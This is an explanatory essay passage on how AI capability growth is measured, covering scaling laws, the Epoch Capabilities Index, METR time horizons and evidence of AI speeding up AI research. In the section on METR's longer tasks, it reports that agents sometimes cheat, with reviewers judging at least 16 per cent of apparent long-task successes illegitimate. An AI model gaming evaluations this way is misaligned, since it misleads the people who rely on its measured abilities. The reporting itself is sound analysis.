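To get the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, which was Hoffmann and colleagues' goal, the corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers now often train smaller models on many more tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens in 2023, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, nearly 1,900 per parameter, in 2024. The two runs used similar amounts of compute, and the smaller model scores 116 on the ECI, compared with 114 for the larger one.

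Newer formulas also predict loss better. The formula in *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with an older way of linking parameters and data. When it was fitted to one large collection of training runs, its error in predicting bigger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, and its error in predicting runs with more data was less than half. The two formulas did about equally well on the most distant predictions, which matter most for forecasting.

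A larger change came with reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024. After learning to predict text, these models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt many problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. When given a question after training, they work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Chinchilla's formula covers neither use of compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished.

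Ord (2025) argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning scales poorly by itself and helps mostly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. If so, much of the gain requires extra compute for every answer, whereas a better pretrained model improves each answer without further training. Still, Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models performed as well on some science and mathematics benchmarks as older models would have with roughly ten times the training compute. The two findings are compatible, because reinforcement learning can use compute efficiently at first and still have sharply diminishing returns later.

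Compute for running trained models also matters to the self-improvement loop, because automated AI researchers would depend on it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in one year, while its computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6.

### How much capability compute buys

On the ECI, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Epoch AI calculates the index from benchmark scores, without using compute or release dates, so this relationship isn't built into it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a slope of about 6.5 using natural logarithms, which means the ECI rises by about 4.5 points when compute doubles and about 15 points when it grows tenfold.

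A hundredfold increase in compute would therefore add 30 points. That is more than the 24-point gap between GPT-4, which scored 126 in 2023, and GPT-5, which scored 150 in 2025, though the same increase lowers Chinchilla's loss by only 4.4 per cent. Each extra point still requires about 17 per cent more compute than the last, so returns measured in points diminish. Cunningham and colleagues call 6.5 an elasticity only because they define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI, which makes returns look strongly superlinear.

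The slope may be too high because it comes from comparing many different models, and newer models have usually had both more compute and better methods. The comparison therefore attributes to compute some of the gains that came from better methods. Ho and colleagues avoided this by comparing only models with the same algorithms and data, within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family. Their average slope, converted to the ECI's scale, is about 4 points each time compute grows by a factor of e.

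Even that figure is rough, because there were only four models per generation and the slopes ranged from about 3 to 5. Newer ECI scores give different results. Llama 2's score rises 15 points from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, a slope of about 6.5. Llama 3.1's score rises 14 points from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, a slope of 3.5. The uncertainty ranges for the smallest models' scores are more than 15 points wide.

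### Comparing the inputs with the observed trend

The slope and the input trends predict how fast the ECI should rise. If training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 13.5. The natural logarithm of 13.5 is 2.6, and multiplying that by the slope of 6.5 gives about 17 points a year. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

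That looks like a good match, but other reasonable assumptions give very different answers. The table keeps compute growth at 4.5 times a year and varies the other assumptions.

| ECI points per factor of e | Efficiency grows 3× a year | 6× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| 6.5 | 17 | 21 | 25 |

The slope of 4 with sixfold efficiency growth comes closest to 14, but the match isn't independent confirmation. Ho and colleagues calculated the sixfold figure by subtracting the part explained by compute from the observed rise in capability, so adding the two parts back together necessarily gives roughly the original trend.

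A bigger problem is that the figures for compute growth come mostly from before 2025. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, models without reasoning training improved by only about 6 points a year, well below every prediction in the table. Perhaps the best models of those years used less extra compute than the general trend implies, or perhaps extra compute raised capability by less than the predictions assume. The ECI has risen faster since then, although Ho thinks that training compute grew little in the year before his essay. If it had not grown at all, efficiency would have had to improve almost ninefold a year to produce 14 points a year with a slope of 6.5, or 33-fold with a slope of 4.

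Steady exponential growth in the inputs would produce a straight line on the ECI even without any feedback from AI. In the 17-point calculation, growth in training compute accounts for about 10 points a year and better efficiency for the other 7. Most of the compute growth comes from spending, so more than half of the predicted progress would occur even if AI contributed nothing to research.

Feedback could account for much of the remaining 7 points or almost none of them. Staff, experiments and AI tools all help to raise efficiency, and the threefold yearly gain doesn't show how much each contributed. If AI doubled the pace of this research, efficiency would grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, and the ECI would rise by another 7 points a year. That would be a very large effect on research, but 7 points is only half the spread of predictions in the table. Even the jump from 6 to 14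 points a year isn't clear evidence of feedback, because it came when people introduced a new kind of training.

Acceleration would be self-sustaining only if efficiency kept growing faster while compute and staff stayed constant. If training compute stopped growing, efficiency would have to grow 13.5-fold a year instead of 3-fold to maintain the 17-point pace. Its growth would have to speed up further for the line to bend upwards.

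## Whether capability itself grows exponentially depends on how it is measured

Chess programs improve either linearly or exponentially, depending on the scale. Players compare their strength by Elo rating, and only the gap between two ratings matters. Leaving draws aside, a lead of D points gives the stronger player odds of 10^(D/400) to 1, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 50 points a year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of winning grow exponentially, multiplying by 10 every eight years.

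| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of beating the opponent | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same program, but the lead rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially by a third each year, and the share of games won levels off just below 100 per cent.

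*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this confuses research on AI progress. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so researchers who report linear improvement in chess programs could just as truthfully report exponential improvement. This weakens one of Thorstad's arguments, because the 2022 survey he cites as finding only linear gains in chess measured them in Elo points.

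### Hours of human work

METR's time horizon is measured in hours and minutes, so one value can be called twice another, whereas nobody can say whether a player with an Elo rating of 2,000 is twice as good as one rated 1,000. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR collects tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of them as quickly as they can. The average time (geometric mean) of those who succeed becomes the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the task's length. The time horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate is 50 per cent.

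The curve has the same form as the chess formula, with the task in place of the opponent. If a model has a two-hour horizon and its odds of success halve each time task length doubles, it will complete 67 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 33 per cent of four-hour tasks. Real results are less smooth. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

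A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily replace two hours of an employee's day. The people METR times are new to the project, so they resemble new recruits more than experienced staff, and the tasks have clearer goals than most real work.

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. METR also fitted a straight line and a hyperbola to the data up to March 2025, but the exponential fitted much better than either.

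The pace has looked faster since then, partly because METR changed the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89, even though the models were largely the same. On the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 55 per cent longer and that of one version of GPT-4 was 57 per cent shorter, so the line between them became steeper.

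The next table combines METR's January estimates, in the first four rows, with later figures from several sources.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2–7 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
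| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week | |

The range that Cotra (2026) reported for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* is so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* therefore gives only a minimum for that model's horizon.

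In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from The Information, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also gives a recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

### How much the horizons depend on the tasks

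*How to game the METR plot*, an online post, objects that METR had only 14 tasks that take people one to four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons fell in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60 per cent of the tasks of one to two hours, but METR estimated its horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every task of two to four hours. There were only six of those, and most were cybersecurity contests, which Anthropic may have chosen not to train the model for. METR has published descriptions of the tasks, so a developer could also raise its model's horizon, deliberately or not, by training on similar ones.

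METR's longer tasks have other problems. People had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set, so the other lengths were estimates. Agents also sometimes cheat, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours to be illegitimate. The choice of statistical method matters more as models approach the benchmark's ceiling. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected an error, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

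The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts an exponential curve up or down without changing its doubling time.

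A measurement error that affects only some task lengths can change the measured growth rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models' horizons passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so horizons probably grew faster in those years than the models' underlying ability.

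The exponential shape comes partly from how the task lengths are distributed. A METR employee, replying to *How to game the METR plot* in a personal capacity, said that the tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of their length, and that models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Each extra percentage point therefore multiplies the horizon instead of adding a fixed amount to it. Another reader gave the overall scores of three models as 66 per cent for o3, 70 per cent for GPT-5 and 75 per cent for Opus 4.5. By METR's estimates at the time, Opus 4.5 had about three times the horizon of o3 and twice that of GPT-5. A chart of the raw scores would have shown the same progress as a modest-looking gain of nine points in a year.

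Neither chart is wrong, but the horizon is more useful for predicting which jobs an agent could take over, because employers care how long a piece of work takes. A model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable, though, and METR expects horizons to differ by several factors of ten between kinds of work.

### Small gains in reliability

Small improvements in a model's accuracy make a larger difference on long tasks. Suppose a task has many steps, a model gets each one right with the same probability, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the probability is 99 per cent, the chance of completing n steps is 0.99^n, which falls to one half after 69 steps. In general, the number of steps that the model completes half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step.

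| Reliability per step | Error rate | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 7 |
| 99% | 1% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the chain of steps that a system can reliably complete ten times as long.

Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun and colleagues tested this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. The models needed no knowledge or plan of their own, so the experiment measured only how well they carried out steps. Even small models made almost no mistakes on the first turn, but larger ones stayed accurate for many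 more turns, so a test of single steps would have missed most of the benefit of size.

However, the steps were not independent. A model became more likely to make mistakes once its earlier ones appeared in the conversation, and using a larger model didn't fix this. Models that reasoned before answering avoided the problem. With reasoning, GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in one turn, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

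Real agents can also notice and fix mistakes, which the simple formula leaves out. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

The shape of the curve depends on how the error rate falls. If the error rate halves every four months, the chain grows exponentially, doubling in length every four months. If it instead starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth of a percentage point each month, the chain has about 69/(1 − 0.1t) steps after t months. It doubles after 5 months, again after another 2.5 and then after another 1.25, and it becomes infinite after ten months, when the error rate reaches zero. This is the same hyperbola that a growth exponent of 2 produced, but here it requires no feedback.

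Ord uses a similar example, in which a system's average time between failures goes to infinity when its reliability reaches 100 per cent. METR's time horizon behaves in much the same way. An infinite time horizon would mean only that an AI system could do the kinds of task in METR's collection perfectly, at any length. The system might still be uncreative, or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

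A measure that compares models with people can also give an infinite horizon before reliability is perfect. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so if a model's success rate falls no faster than theirs, there may be no length at which people overtake it. The online discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from such a measure. That figure, about 840,000 years, reflects the method more than Claude's abilities.

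### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grows linearly over time, while the time horizon grows exponentially. Epoch AI designed the index because no single benchmark stays useful long enough to compare models from different years. Strong models soon get nearly everything right on older benchmarks, and weak models get nearly everything wrong on newer ones.

Epoch AI gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s. It then looks for the values that best reproduce all the published scores with the formula

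score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Results from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is, so the index can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI then rescales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

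The ECI uses the same formula as Elo ratings in chess, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. On any one benchmark, each extra ECI point multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by a fixed factor. Linear growth in the ECI therefore means exponential growth in those ratios, just as linear growth in Elo ratings means exponential growth in the odds of winning.

According to Epoch AI's data insight of September 2026, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If METR's time horizon has grown tenfold a year over roughly the same period, 14 ECI points correspond to a tenfold longer horizon and about 4 points to a doubling. The two charts show largely the same pace of progress, although it looks steady on the ECI chart and explosive on METR's.

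*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it a few days later. Fable 5.2 came out 15 months after GPT-5 and scored 24 points more, a rate of about 19 points a year. That is faster than the earlier trend, but the rate is calculated from just two models.

### Measures that stay flat and then jump

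Some measures of capability stay near zero for years and then rise sharply. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of results by AI. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined. This pace equals 64 a year, 16 times the previous single-year record of four.

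Neither the ECI nor the time horizon sped up by anywhere near a factor of 16, but a smooth rise in ability can still produce such a jump. For example, on a list of 100 equally hard problems, the odds that AI can solve each one might start at 1 to 1,000 and grow tenfold each year. AI could then probably solve none of them at the start, about 1 after one year, 9 after two, 50 after three and 91 after four. The odds grow exponentially throughout, but the number of solved problems rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off because the list runs out. At the recent pace, mathematicians and AI would finish the remaining 68 problems on djbinder's list in about 13 months.

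The count also depends on how many of the problems people give to AI and how much compute they spend on each, so it doesn't show that AI's mathematical ability began to grow 16 times as fast. But it is strong evidence that the progress on benchmarks is real, because nobody could train a model on answers that did not exist. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of AI's results were counterexamples, an easy type of result, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

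Other abilities may still be in the flat part of such a curve. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI in METR's November update, and that the METR researchers who scored the tests found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A chart of useful AI-designed tests would stay at zero whether or not models were getting close to designing one.

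### Why the curves became steeper

*METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January revision, found that capability began to grow roughly twice as fast in about early 2024, on both METR's and Epoch AI's measures. AI research assistants can't have been the main cause. By Anthropic's account, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company added to its codebase before February 2025.

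*METR Time Horizons* suggests reinforcement learning as the more likely cause. Developers could scale it up very quickly at first because it used only a small part of their compute. The analysis therefore predicted that progress would return to its older, slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would use a large share of compute. If the doubling time of 3.6 months is right, this slowdown hadn't happened by November 2026.

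The evidence of AI's influence is better for the period since October 2025, though most of it concerns one company, Anthropic. The company calculates its own version of the ECI, which includes models it hasn't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) follows Anthropic's estimates through its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in a later card for a Haiku model.

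METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to investigate the speed-up. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and the use of AI. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 per cent range 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period already includes most of the gains from reasoning models, so the arrival of those models alone doesn't explain the difference.

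The estimate is less certain than that range implies. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

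A single unusually large model could also make the line look steeper. If a company trains one model with far more compute than usual, scores jump once and then keep rising at the old pace. Over a few months, this jump is hard to distinguish from a lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos Preview with no other change in pace. But he argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper line. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

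METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, although it thinks other causes probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier pace instead of 1.9 times. The guess depends on evidence from inside the company, because the curve would look the same whatever the cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can check the speed-up better than its cause.

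Anthropic's safety policy takes the cause of a speed-up into account. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" requires that progress be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and that the speed-up plausibly come from AI rather than from compute or other inputs. Anthropic has said that it may meet the threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

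If AI did double the pace, that would be strong evidence of feedback but not yet of self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic's compute also grew during those months.

### What survives a change of scale

Stretching the vertical axis unevenly can turn any curve that always rises into a straight line. A speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's index would therefore be larger or smaller on a scale that spaced the same models differently.

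The choice of scale doesn't affect how long it takes to get from one level of capability to another, however. If one laboratory needs a year to get from GPT-5's level to Fable 5.2's, and another needs six months with AI doing much of the research, the second takes half as long on every scale. Comparing these times would avoid much of the argument about units, though a laboratory that follows another has an easier task because it can copy the other's methods.

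Ord works out which kinds of growth survive when one measure is the logarithm of another, as an Elo rating is of playing strength.

| Equation for A | Growth of A | Growth of log A |
|---|---|---|
| dA/dt = kA | Exponential | Straight line |
| dA/dt = kA log A | Double exponential | Exponential |
| dA/dt = kA² | Singular | Singular, at the same date |

Taking the logarithm turns exponential growth into linear growth and double-exponential growth into exponential growth. Singular growth remains singular, because if a quantity passes every finite limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm. The logarithm grows more slowly before that date, though. In the earlier example, where A starts at 1 and reaches infinity after ten years, A is 120 a month before the end, while its natural logarithm is only 4.8.

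So people who disagree about whether AI capability is growing linearly or exponentially may just be measuring it differently. A disagreement about singular growth is more substantial, as long as both sides use measures that Ord calls "similar", meaning that neither measure can grow without limit unless the other does too.

The average time between failures, which has no maximum, becomes infinite when the percentage of correct answers reaches its maximum of 100. Ord compares this to an infinity in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which appeared at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates and not from the black hole itself. An infinite time horizon could similarly be an artefact of the chosen measure, and so could the hyperbola from the reliability example.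 To find out, one would have to check whether another measure without a maximum, such as the speed at which AI makes new discoveries, was also growing without limit.

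## How growth in inputs is mistaken for growth in capability

Several well-known arguments for takeoff, a rapid rise of AI to far beyond human ability, start with a measurable input, such as calculations per dollar, and end with a claim about intelligence. The measurements are often accurate, but it is a mistake to treat growth in the input as growth in capability. Sceptics have made the same mistake and announced stalls that never happened.

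### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) compared 49 twentieth-century calculating machines and computers by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. That number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He estimated that a human brain does 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections doing 200 calculations per second). He projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049.

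These are forecasts about hardware. But Kurzweil also wrote that by 2100 machine intelligence would be "trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence", which treats calculations per second as a measure of intelligence. The switch from computation to capability is easiest to see in The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress* (2008), which describes a billionfold increase since the 1960s in the computation that a dollar buys and predicts "another billionfold increase in capability" over the next 25 years. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil made nearly the same forecast, but only for computation.

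Someone who can run one mind could run a billion copies of it with a billion times as much computing power, but each copy would be no more intelligent than the original.

Kurzweil knew that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come largely from copying the design of the human brain, with the help of scanning robots the size of blood cells by 2030. His case for superhuman intelligence therefore depends on that forecast as well as on the price of computing. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical essay, quotes his prediction that by 2029 AI will "do everything that any human being can do". That date may be close to right, but developers have made their progress so far by training models on huge amounts of text, not by scanning brains.

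His mathematics also gives feedback a smaller role than the name of the law suggests. W is knowledge of how to build computers, and computing power per dollar is proportional to it. If that power adds to knowledge at a steady rate, then dW/dt = cW, which is an ordinary exponential with a growth exponent of 1. To match the shrinking doubling times, Kurzweil added spending on computation, N, and assumed that it grows exponentially by itself:

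dW/dt = cNW

The percentage growth rate is now cN, which rises only because N does. The acceleration comes from money outside the loop, so it isn't self-sustaining. The acceleration also hasn't continued for AI chips. Kurzweil's fitted formula implies that computing per dollar would be growing about 2.1-fold a year by 2023, but Epoch AI measures 1.49-fold a year since then.

### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

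Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people, published an essay called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he argues that AI could well be doing the jobs of AI researchers and engineers by 2027. Believing this, he writes, "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

The main line on his graph is effective compute, plotted in orders of magnitude. Beside it he puts a ladder of human abilities:

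| Model | Year | Training compute (calculations) | Aschenbrenner's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 4 × 10^21 | Preschooler |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | Elementary-school pupil |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 | Smart high-school student |
| Forecast | End of 2027 | 100 to 1,000 times GPT-4's | AI researcher or engineer |

He estimates that effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms, grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4. His best guess was about 5 more by the end of 2027, and he concludes that this should bring another equally large jump in ability.

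Some evidence supports inferring growth in ability from growth in compute. Aschenbrenner points out that scaling trends have held over more than 15 orders of magnitude of effective compute. He says benchmark scores also improve smoothly, and that seeing this is usually a matter of "finding the right log-log graph". For example, he cites OpenAI's finding that success on coding problems followed a consistent trend as compute grew a millionfold. Later evidence from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also supports him, since the index rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

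None of this shows what score an AI would need to be able to do research. He relies on the ladder for that, though he calls such comparisons "difficult and flawed". The ladder has three known rungs, and the next one may not be the same distance away. He jokes that AI is developing about three times as fast as a child, so four years of progress equal roughly 12 years of growing up. Another 12 years would take a high-school graduate to about 30, but most 30-year-olds can't do AI research.

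The graph also leaves out what he calls "unhobbling", which includes tools, step-by-step reasoning and other ways to get more out of a trained model. He thinks these gains matter about as much as compute but can't put them on the same scale. On one set of METR's tasks, GPT-4's success rate rose from 5 per cent for the raw model to nearly 40 per cent with later training and better tools. Capability can therefore rise a lot while the main line on the graph stays flat.

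In the next chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he imagines 100 million automated researchers making a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. That would be at least five more orders of magnitude. He again equates this with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, this time starting from the level of expert researchers. A 100,000-fold saving in training compute might make such systems vastly more intelligent, but we have no person or exam above that level to measure how much more.

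### How Aschenbrenner's forecasts have fared

His forecasts for inputs have been fairly accurate. He expected training compute to grow about 3.2-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 calculations and that Grok 4 used about 24 times as many in 2025, which was ahead of his trend. The trend implies about 70 times GPT-4's compute by December 2026, but Grok 4's training run was still the largest known to Epoch AI in mid-2026. Laboratories may have trained larger models without disclosing it. Physical capacity is ahead of his forecast. He expected a cluster of about a million H100-class chips in 2026, and the largest data centre known to Epoch AI now has the equivalent of 1.5 million.

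Aschenbrenner's benchmark forecasts also held up. He expected models to master GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, within "the next generation or two". The best model scored about 60 per cent when he wrote. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) reports a score of 94.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A few months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, Aschenbrenner foresaw that models would gain a lot by thinking for longer before answering.

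Leopold Aschenbrenner's business forecasts were less accurate. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) found in March that AI revenue was running at no more than $60 billion a year, while he had forecast $100 billion by the middle of the year. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) says he was wrong to expect openly released models to fade, since in June they were only about three to six months behind the best closed models. AI did much of the work on both evaluations, including all of the analysis in the first.

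The scorecard left the central forecast open because no AI had shown that it could do research from start to finish. The forecast's deadline is still more than a year away. Since the scorecard, METR's time horizon has reached about a work week, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested wrote research papers that clearly failed. Aschenbrenner's track record so far is good evidence that more effective compute makes AI more capable, but his forecasts haven't yet been tested at the level of ability that matters most to his argument.

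### Reading a loop into an exponential

Exponentially growing inputs can make capability grow exponentially without any feedback, as the input-output table near the beginning showed. So exponential growth in capability doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding up its own development.

METR's time horizon grew eight- to tenfold a year between 2022 and 2025, according to Import AI's figures. Most of that growth came before coding agents did much of the labs' work, so growth this fast doesn't require a strong self-improvement loop.

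Zero Shot Press' *The Recursive Loop*, a self-published book chapter, charts the shrinking gaps between major model releases and attributes them to each generation of AI helping to develop the next. But laboratories were also doubling or tripling their staff each year, and any company can release models more often by changing less each time. The chapter then supposes that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex cut the time or cost of its own training by 10 to 20 per cent. It assumes without argument that a more capable successor would contribute even more, which is Chalmers's proportionality thesis again.

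Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more careful. It reports that time horizons now double every four months instead of seven, but adds that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI is speeding up AI development, so it uses evidence from inside the company for that.

### Counting workers and code

Other arguments treat the amount of research work as if it were the speed of progress. Dean Ball, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, forecast in his essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that each laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, a roughly hundredfold increase. In Jones's equation, a hundredfold increase in research work speeds up progress by a factor of 100^λ, which is 100 if λ is 1, 10 if λ is 0.5, and about 4 if λ is 0.3.

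Aschenbrenner doesn't mistake growth in inputs for growth in capability. He expects about a million times more research effort to speed up progress tenfold, an estimate he considers conservative. That corresponds to a λ of only about 0.17, so a hundredfold increase in the workforce would slightly more than double the pace. He also reports that a friend, James Bradbury, asks why tens of thousands of academic researchers don't contribute more to the leading laboratories' progress if extra effort matters so much. A likely reason is that academics have far less compute, and a huge AI workforce could run short of it too.

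A workforce that grows and then stays the same size raises the pace of progress only once, so even an accurate conversion from workers to speed doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating.

The amount of code written is an even less direct measure. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, use of the phrase "recursive self-improvement" surged on social media after Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code. Anthropic called that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Spending on AI tools can mislead in the same way. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. At that rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, but that would not mean research had become 4,000 times as fast.

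### Seeing a stall that isn't there

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by treating poor returns on one input, or flat scores on one test, as evidence that progress has ended.

MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, came out in 2021, when the best models solved about 5 per cent of them. Its creators wrote that simply making models bigger would be "impractical for achieving strong mathematical reasoning if scaling trends continue", and that new algorithms would probably be necessary. By June 2022 the best score had reached 50 per cent, well above the range professional forecasters had predicted in August 2021. Situational Awareness reports that the median machine-learning researcher had been even more pessimistic than the forecasters. By 2024 the best models scored over 90 per cent.

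"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" was partly right, because better methods did matter. The model that reached 50 per cent on the benchmark answered each question 64 times and took the most common answer. But the pessimists underestimated how soon such simple techniques would work.

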